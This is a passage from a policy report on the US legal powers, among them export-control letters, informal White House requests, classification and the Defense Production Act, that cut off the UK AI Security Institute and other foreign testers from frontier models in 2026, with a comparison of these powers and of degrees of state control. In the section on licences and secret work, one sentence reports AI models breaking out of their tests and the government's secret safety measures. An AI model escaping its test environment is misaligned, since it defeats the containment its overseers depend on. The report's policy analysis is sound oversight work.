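Anthropic's executives met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on Monday 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the ban, arguing that it hampered people who repair software. By the end of the week, Trump was praising the company's quick compliance in an interview, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

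On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence. Bove counted more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list, and Chatham House noted that every partner was American. The wording, which Reddie quotes, also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations. A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but the French government's cyber agency could not. The government now sorted users by their employer's nationality instead of their own. This step is better evidence of how the government treated allies than the original order, because the government chose whom to let back in and allied agencies were not on the list.

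In the same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal. Although it was not an order, the request had much the same effect as Lutnick's letter, and it left no legal text for anyone to challenge.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised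 to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It thus made firmer promises to the American government in the same month that foreign governments found out how little they could rely on its promises to them.

The controls lasted 18 days, but some groups waited far longer to use the models, as the table shows. It counts from 12 June.

| Group | Model | When access resumed | Days without it |
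|---|---|---|---|
| Listed American organisations | Mythos 5 | Permission on 26 June | 14 |
| The public worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5 | By 25 July | Unknown, at most 43 |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | 10 September | 90 |

Lifting the controls allowed Anthropic to restore foreign access, but the company still decided, in coordination with the American government, who could use the restricted model and when. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks. By then, Anthropic had released a successor, which the agency did not have.

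### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September. According to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times story, UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. Members of parliament had voiced concern as early as 2024 that the institute was not receiving some models, so this may be only the first case to become public. Anthropic gave no explanation, but it had said at launch that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the government to add international partners.

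British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In public, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, was asked about the withheld model in the House of Commons.

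Commentators disagreed over whether this was a single decision or part of a trend. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called it the start of a trend. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, testing models in a guarded room would not remove the motive for restricting access. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that British regulation of online speech had reduced goodwill toward Britain, which would make access a bargaining chip in an unrelated dispute. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worried about safety more generally, because he thinks UK AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The Next Web proposed waiting for the next launch to settle the question.

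That launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported the request from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, for both companies to hold new models back. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are the two models that Kelly counted as withheld by Anthropic.

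The official who defended the request called the American review a standing policy. But a few weeks earlier, Britain had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless American testers had already finished with the model. They may have, since developers could send a model to both governments in turn. Even so, if the policy had long existed, it had not previously stopped pre-release testing in Britain, and neither government had mentioned it in public.

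The two companies seem to have cooperated without a legal order. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, while OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate because two of its models had recently been shut down and it had been told this could happen again. OpenAI had delayed its own launch in June. Neither company had much to gain by defying the White House for a foreign institute that was not a paying customer.

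Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's new model. Anthropic sold Opus 5.5 to the public, so the institute could still examine it after launch as a customer would, but it had missed the chance to report problems beforehand. It could not buy Mythos 5.1. The institute continued its work on older models, and on 28 September it published its findings about supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

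### The October reversal and after

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the report credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and said that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not clear whether the White House had ever asked Google DeepMind to hold models back. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to a request for comment, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

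The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Nobody has published the date of the request. Butcher writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, it was already in force when the model came out on 1 September, and UK AISI would have gone at least 40 days without its usual access to Anthropic's strongest model. The Telegraph's report established only that developers could share models again if they chose to.

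Britain still spoke out about AI safety after the reversal. On 12 October Narayan was due to warn in a London speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Burnham had already promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards, an aim Trump does not share. This is some evidence that an overseer who depends on goodwill can still speak publicly, but it is limited because ministers criticised the companies in general terms and, as far as is publicly known, avoided attacking Anthropic or the White House over the withheld models.

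It remains unclear whether UK AISI tested the models released in November and December before they launched. In the two weeks after the reversal it published work on biological models and on its own July incident, but no evaluation of a new release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November that access had returned, but named no model the institute had tested since. In early December AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator, carried the headline that OpenAI models had solved what was described as the hardest British cyber test. That suggests the institute, or somebody using its tests, had the models by then, but not that it had them before launch. Ministers decline to say which models the institute is testing, so they are unlikely to settle the matter, and outsiders could not easily tell whether normal testing had resumed.

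### How far the two episodes test the argument

The June order applied to everybody, so it is poor evidence that Washington wants to stop foreign testing in particular. The events of September are better evidence, because British testers had to wait for American agencies while customers around the world could buy Opus 5.5. The pattern also fits the expectation that restrictions tighten as models become more capable. Some early users kept Mythos Preview while officials shut off its stronger successor, and only American organisations received Mythos 5.1.

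Two things complicate that reading. First, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that dispute may explain some of the severity in June. But OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in September it received the same request as Anthropic. Second, both restrictions ended quickly. If officials had been determined to keep strong models from foreigners, they probably would not have let Fable 5 back onto the world market within three weeks.

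The June and September restrictions ended for different reasons. In June, Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and a stock market listing to prepare for, security companies wanted their tools back, and even the NSA was going without, so an overseer asking for the controls to be lifted had powerful interests on its side. In September nobody in the United States lost a product, so Britain had to rely mainly on its own lobbying, which apparently worked. That is encouraging for allied diplomacy, but it is only one case, and the administration was softening its general position on AI safety at about the same time.

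The government did not classify information or take over a company in either episode. Classified information is restricted to people with security clearance and a need to know. Anthropic could therefore publish its objections within hours of Lutnick's letter, journalists could print his wording, and ministers in London could complain about a model by name. If the government had classified Mythos 5.1 as a military secret, Anthropic could not have announced its launch, and the Financial Times might never have discovered that UK AISI had missed it.

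## Which legal powers could the United States use to cut off foreign testers?

The American government used an export-control letter in June 2026 and an informal request in September. It left other powers unused both times, including classification, patent secrecy orders and the Defense Production Act. Some of the powers can stop all access, from model weights to conversations with a developer's engineers, while others can stop only part of it. Some are also much harder to fight in court.

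### Export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes rules that apply to every company, as it did for frontier AI in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that this rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule had exceptions for companies based in Britain and other close allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. When Anthropic released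 Fable 5 a year later, no published control covered it.

BIS can also act without a public rule by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain exports as soon as the company receives it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so a company that thinks a letter is unlawful still has good reason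 to obey it before challenging it.

These rules still apply if a tester travels to the United States, because under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. Letting a British engineer read a model's controlled source code in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Britain. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Foreign government agencies also count as foreign persons, so an American citizen on UK AISI's staff probably could not receive a controlled model on the institute's behalf.

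The June letter also applied to indirect use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the letter could cover any internal tool or automated agent that passes prompts to a restricted model, as overseers' evaluation software does. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the letter had cut off UK AISI while the institute was evaluating the models.

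US export controls also cover spoken and written exchanges that reveal controlled technology, so a developer's engineer might need a licence to explain a restricted model's architecture to a foreign tester by phone. Sharing only a test result, such as the fact that a model completed a simulated attack, probably does not require a licence because it reveals little about how to build the model.

Lutnick decided both when to impose the controls and when to relax them. In his letter to Anthropic of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that the model would end up in the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But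 the department had published no criteria that a foreign agency could try to meet.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), so a second letter of this kind might do less damage to Americans. If the company can now block only foreigners, American customers would have less reason to demand that the government lift the next ban, and foreign testers would lose the support that helped end the first one.

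### The grounds of the June letter

In the June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

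Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the provision applies to a defined set of countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that ignores both country and purpose. The government could reply that a Chinese agency might get in through an account in any country, including a British tester's, but that reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful technology.

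The difficulty with section 4817 is procedural. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026) to ask whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the section required, before it treated the models as an emerging technology. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access.

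### Whether remote use is an export

Even if Commerce may control a model, using it from abroad is not necessarily an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions remain on the bureau's website and that industry relies on them widely. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, since nothing has been revealed. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, a step that would probably be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power.

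One possible argument for treating access to a model as a release is that foreigners may be able to copy its abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with how the regulations treat ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

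The government's better argument concerns what the model writes. The regulations control information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, accepts that a model's answers could arguably fall under this definition. He thinks that whether this would justify a ban on all foreign use depends on how well the developer's filters stop dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and did not mention particular answers.

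This argument is weak for ordinary customers, who mostly see harmless text, but stronger for a foreign overseer. When UK AISI tests a model with its filters off, any attack code the model writes looks much more like controlled technology than a contract summary does.

Lawyers have fewer doubts about weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. The government is therefore on firm legal ground if it stops a developer from handing over weights. Its authority to stop foreigners from typing prompts, which is most of what foreign overseers now do, is uncertain.

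Harvard Law Review also considers whether the president could use emergency economic powers instead. American sanctions on Russia under those powers already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using the powers to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury office that runs the sanctions also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

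### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the June letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, which uses Anthropic's models in its software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and they could no longer do their jobs. On 23 June Legion sued the federal government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order suspending it during the case, The Next Web reported.

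Legion argued that the government had gone beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion as saying that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". This mattered because Legion had to show that the government, not its supplier, had caused the harm.

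American companies usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. Congress exempted export controls from that kind of review, so Legion, like any plaintiff challenging them, had to argue that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case once its developers had the models back. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again, and a ban of a few weeks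 can achieve its purpose and end before a court decides anything.

Anthropic was better placed to sue than Legion was, but it negotiated. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results from cooperation than from litigation. That is sensible advice for a developer, which wants its product back on the market, but it does little for a foreign overseer, because the developer can settle on terms that leave the overseer out.

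Developers can win when they do sue. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. The government was expected to contest the decision. The ruling came about five months after Anthropic sued in March, and it depended on evidence of retaliation that a carefully drafted export letter would not supply.

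UK AISI would be in a weaker position than either company. It has no contract guaranteeing it access to a model, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the American Constitution. The institute would need a developer or an American customer to bring the case.

### Classification

Unlike export control, classification makes the information secret. Officials authorized by the president can classify information immediately, without approval from a court or Congress, if they judge that disclosing it could damage national security.

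The United States cannot classify every AI model. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets the government classify information only if it owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers does not normally meet that test, even if officials consider it dangerous.

The government can classify its own findings. If the NSA runs Mythos against classified networks and finds flaws, it can classify the results, since the order lists vulnerabilities of national security systems among the subjects that officials may classify. Anthropic staff who learned of those results under a security clearance could not share or discuss them with a British tester, even if the tester were still free to use the same model.

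The government can bring a firm's own work under secrecy through contracts. A contract for a classified project specifies which information is secret, and the company agrees to protect it in approved buildings with cleared staff. Normally only American citizens receive clearances, though the government can give foreigners limited access in rare cases. If a developer adapted its model for an intelligence agency by training it on secret data, the weights of that version would be classified, but the public version would not. If the government instead paid for the developer's next main model and specified that its abilities were secret, foreign testers could lose access to the whole model line.

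A company can refuse such a contract, which makes this route slower than an export letter. Once the company signs, though, the secrecy lasts longer, because the company can no longer decide to restore a foreign tester's access. The American government can share classified information with an ally, as it does with Britain under long-standing security agreements, but it chooses what to share each time. Working inside the United States does not give a foreign tester a stronger claim to access.

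A special access programme adds restrictions beyond those for ordinary secrets, and officials typically approve each person who may see the material. The government may keep the existence of some of these programmes secret, and an ally that did not know of a programme could not ask to join it.

Courts rarely interfere with classification. The executive order on classification lets people who hold classified information challenge its classification within the government, but this doesn't help a tester who has never seen the information. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but the agency can refuse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch decides who receives a clearance, and judges have mostly stayed out of those decisions since.

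### Nuclear data and patents

Two American laws can make private work secret without a contract. The older one, which goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, covers information on how to design or make nuclear weapons. This information is "restricted data" as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen, and no official has to classify it. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

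A language model can produce restricted data if it gives correct and detailed answers about weapon design. A foreign tester who asks about this may therefore receive information that the developer has no right to share with a foreigner, wherever the tester is. The rule covers a small part of what overseers test, and does not apply to cyberattacks, biology or deception. It matters mostly as a precedent. If Congress passed a similar law for advanced AI, a developer's work could become secret without the developer's consent or a decision by any official.

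The other law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When a defence agency warns the patent office that publishing an application would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, some of them on inventions developed without public money. In 1978 the office imposed one on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. An inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation.

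A secrecy order on a new training method would stop a developer's engineers from explaining the method to a foreign tester, but it would not stop the tester from using a model trained that way. Developers can also avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and they already keep much of their best work as trade secrets.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. It lets the president, or the departments he delegates this power to, require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

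The government has already used the Defense Production Act to get information from AI developers. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without the limits the company had set on military use.

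Officials have used the Defense Production Act to keep supplies from foreign buyers, though Congress did not write it for that purpose. In April 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the government used its allocation power under the act to stop exports of scarce masks and gloves unless the Federal Emergency Management Agency approved them. It also pressed 3M to stop sending masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, and within days the two sides agreed that it could continue the shipments. Canada, a close ally, had no part in the decision and had to rely on diplomacy and the company's resistance.

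The mask precedent fits an AI model awkwardly, because exporting masks leaves fewer for Americans, while a British tester's questions do not use up the model. Before the president can use the act to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. He could more easily make that finding for computing power, which developers do run short of. A government order that took most of a developer's chips could delay foreign evaluations without mentioning foreigners. Whether the act covers access to a model, or conversations between engineers and testers, is much less certain.

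The act might also weaken a foreign overseer's contract, because it protects companies from liability for damages when they break other obligations in order to comply with an order under it. If Britain had a binding agreement with a developer to test every new model, and the US government directed the developer's work elsewhere, an American court would probably not award Britain damages. The developer could sue to cancel the order, but judges tend to defer to the president on what national defence requires.

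The government can also combine the act with classification. A company may normally decline secret work, but the government could try to use a priority order to make it accept a classified contract. The company would have some defences, since the rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale.

### The informal request

The White House needed no legal power to make its September request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which made the request, cannot license or fine anyone. Officials can make such a request by phone, and it can cover anything the developer is free to withhold, including unreleased models, documents and its engineers' time, wherever the tester is located.

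A company may refuse a government request, but it has to consider what might follow. According to David Sacks, as Rozenshtein reports, the June export letter came only after Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. The executive order of 2 June, which set up a review of new models lasting up to 30 days, expressly creates no licensing requirement. But HSF Kramer doubts that companies can treat the review as voluntary while the government can impose export controls on them at short notice. The June letter's legal weakness might therefore matter less than it seems, because if a company complies with a request for fear of such a letter, no court will rule on whether the letter would have been lawful.

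An overseer can hardly challenge a government request that a developer cut off foreign testers. A judge can normally cancel an agency's decision only if it has legal effect, and a request has none. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech they dislike. A developer might argue that sharing its findings with foreign testers is speech, but it would have to sue the government after choosing to comply. A third party would struggle to prove that the company acted because of the request. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed officials for the removal of their social media posts lost largely because they could not show that link.

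The October withdrawal was just as informal, and no published decision binds officials to it. They could make the same request about the next model on the day a developer finishes it.

### The powers compared

| Power | Who decides | Speed | What it reaches | Tester inside the United States | Means of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | Hours | Weights and technical conversation; remote use in doubt; bare test results barely | Covered by the deemed-export rule | Lawsuit by the developer or a customer, on narrow grounds |
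| Classification | Officials with classification authority | Immediate for government findings; private work normally needs a contract | Weights, access, results and conversation, if the government owns, controls or commissioned the work | Excluded unless the government approves | Internal review; courts rarely interfere |
| Restricted data | Congress, by statute | Automatic | Information on nuclear weapons and materials | Covered | Constitutional argument, never settled |
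| Patent secrecy order | Commissioner for patents, at an agency's request | Only after a patent application | Conversation and documents about the invention | Covered, because the inventor must stay silent | Appeal to the commerce secretary; claim for compensation |
| Defense Production Act | President or delegated departments | Days | Computing power and services; access to models uncertain | Same as abroad | Lawsuit by the developer, before deferential judges |
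| Informal request | Any official whom developers want to please | Hours | Whatever the developer agrees to withhold | Same as abroad | Almost none |

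## Would a state-run AI project shut out allied governments?

A state-run project is frontier AI development that a government owns or directs, whether or not the developers keep their legal form. A government can acquire control gradually, and a foreign overseer can lose its access while the developers are still private companies. The table lists seven degrees of control. A government can skip some or adopt several at once.

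| Degree of control | What the host government does | What a foreign overseer could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary preview | Tests models before release, if the developer agrees | As much as before, perhaps later |
| Choice of first recipients | Approves who gets a model early | The public product, and early versions if officials approve |
| Licence for each foreign recipient | Bans foreign access without permission | What the licence allows |
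| Classified contract work | Pays for secret versions or secret uses | Public versions only |
| Public shareholding | Owns part of a developer | No automatic change |
| Single state-run project | Merges or directs the leading developers | What officials choose to show |
| Project shared with allies | Admits allied money and staff | Possibly models still in training, if the ally is a member |

### Who tests first, and who comes next

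A voluntary preview for the host government doesn't reduce a foreign overseer's access if the developer can send its model to both governments at once. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, the American testing centre, evaluate their models before release.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made previews official policy. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners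 together with officials.

The order does not mention allied governments. Even if UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait behind the American agencies, as it did in September. Officials are supposed to choose partners that will promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. British testing arguably serves both aims, but officials could prefer an American bank or power company. The threshold concerns only hacking, so nothing in the order justifies delaying British tests of a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology.

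CAISI has no role in the order (Axios, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). That is bad for foreign overseers because CAISI is UK AISI's partner in joint testing. Some findings may still reach the British government through the NSA's close ties to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But they would arrive as intelligence, which British testers could not publish or freely discuss with the developer. Countries outside the Five Eyes would probably receive less.

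Once the government also chooses who gets a model first, a foreign overseer has to persuade officials as well as the developer. OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 in June, but said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In July, CNBC reported that the government was deciding who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Companies that wanted to join did not know how the government drew up its list, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

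An overseer left off such a list cannot test a restricted model, as happened to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1. Axios wrote in July that shared values were no longer enough for the White House, which now asked how an ally could help the United States win the AI race. A government that supplies chipmaking equipment can answer that more easily than one that looks for faults in American models, even if finding those faults makes the models better.

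### Licences and secret work

Under a licensing system, foreigners have no access unless an official grants it. Trump's order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's two strongest models. The two actions were legally compatible, although Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called this a reversal. The order's disclaimer covers only its section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already had. The order also gives nobody, including Anthropic and foreign governments, a right to enforce it in court.

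The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that government approval became a formal step in releasing a model when the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July. If so, the system is less predictable than open licensing. A licence can name the tester, the models and the conditions, and can last for years, so an ally would know what it had and when to renew it. If approval came by telephone, the ally would have no document to show the next official.

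Classified contracts divide a developer's products into public and secret ones. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Foreign testers can still study the public version, but if the developer has trained a secret model for the military, their results may not describe the strongest model in use. A British estimate of AI's cyberattack abilities could then be accurate for the public model but much too low for the one the American military uses.

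Safety measures can become secret too. On 5 August, Defense One reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures after AI models had broken out of their tests (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). A foreign tester can try to get past a safeguard without knowing how it works. But a foreign overseer can't see measures that protect a model inside the company, such as monitoring of its internal use, and has to take the developer's word that they exist.

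The rules of the preview were also secret. On 9 September, 28 American organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework that his order had called for. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that parts of it may need to stay confidential, but not its standards, requirements and structure. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), large developers had already seen the framework, but most open-source developers had not. Allied governments may have received a private copy, but without one they could not tell whether British tests were compatible with it.

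### Shares and a single project

A public shareholding does not by itself change who can test a model. In 2025 the American government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over foreign access to its models. Even without that veto, a government that owns shares gains when the company sells more abroad and loses when a foreign institute publishes an embarrassing test, so it might welcome foreign customers but discourage foreign oversight.

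The most extreme arrangement is a single project under government control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines how to make such a project safer, without judging whether it is likely or desirable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks.) She notes that the government might not need to nationalise any company, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the act allows this is disputed, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

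A foreign overseer would lose more under a state-run project than under a licence. The project would not need to sell anything, so its best models might never have a public version to test. Outsiders could watch for indirect signs, such as new power stations, large chip orders or well-known researchers who stop publishing. They could learn the size of the project from these signs, but very little about whether its models were safe.

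Hastings-Woodhouse proposes strong internal checks. Staff would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate team that monitors risk, and a board of technical experts could block the training of a new model. The project would also develop ways to verify international agreements that limit AI. But she does not include foreign governments among the recipients of the reports on dangerous abilities, so the United States could oversee its own project carefully without telling its allies anything.

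### The United States in December 2026

By the autumn the American government had a preview of models, a say in who received them early, and classified contracts with the leading developers. It had also kept the right to reimpose the June licences. But it loosened control too, lifting the licences after 18 days and then announcing an agreement that relies mostly on the companies.

That agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start",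 while David Sacks said it proved the companies were taking responsibility.

Five days later Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The work on model control and accountability could lead to anything from better monitoring to direct state control.

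In the most recent step, officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These audits could help foreign overseers if the companies shared the results, because auditors may see internal systems that testers cannot reach from outside. Neither Basu nor Reuters mentions any duty to share or publish the results.

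### The debate over nationalisation

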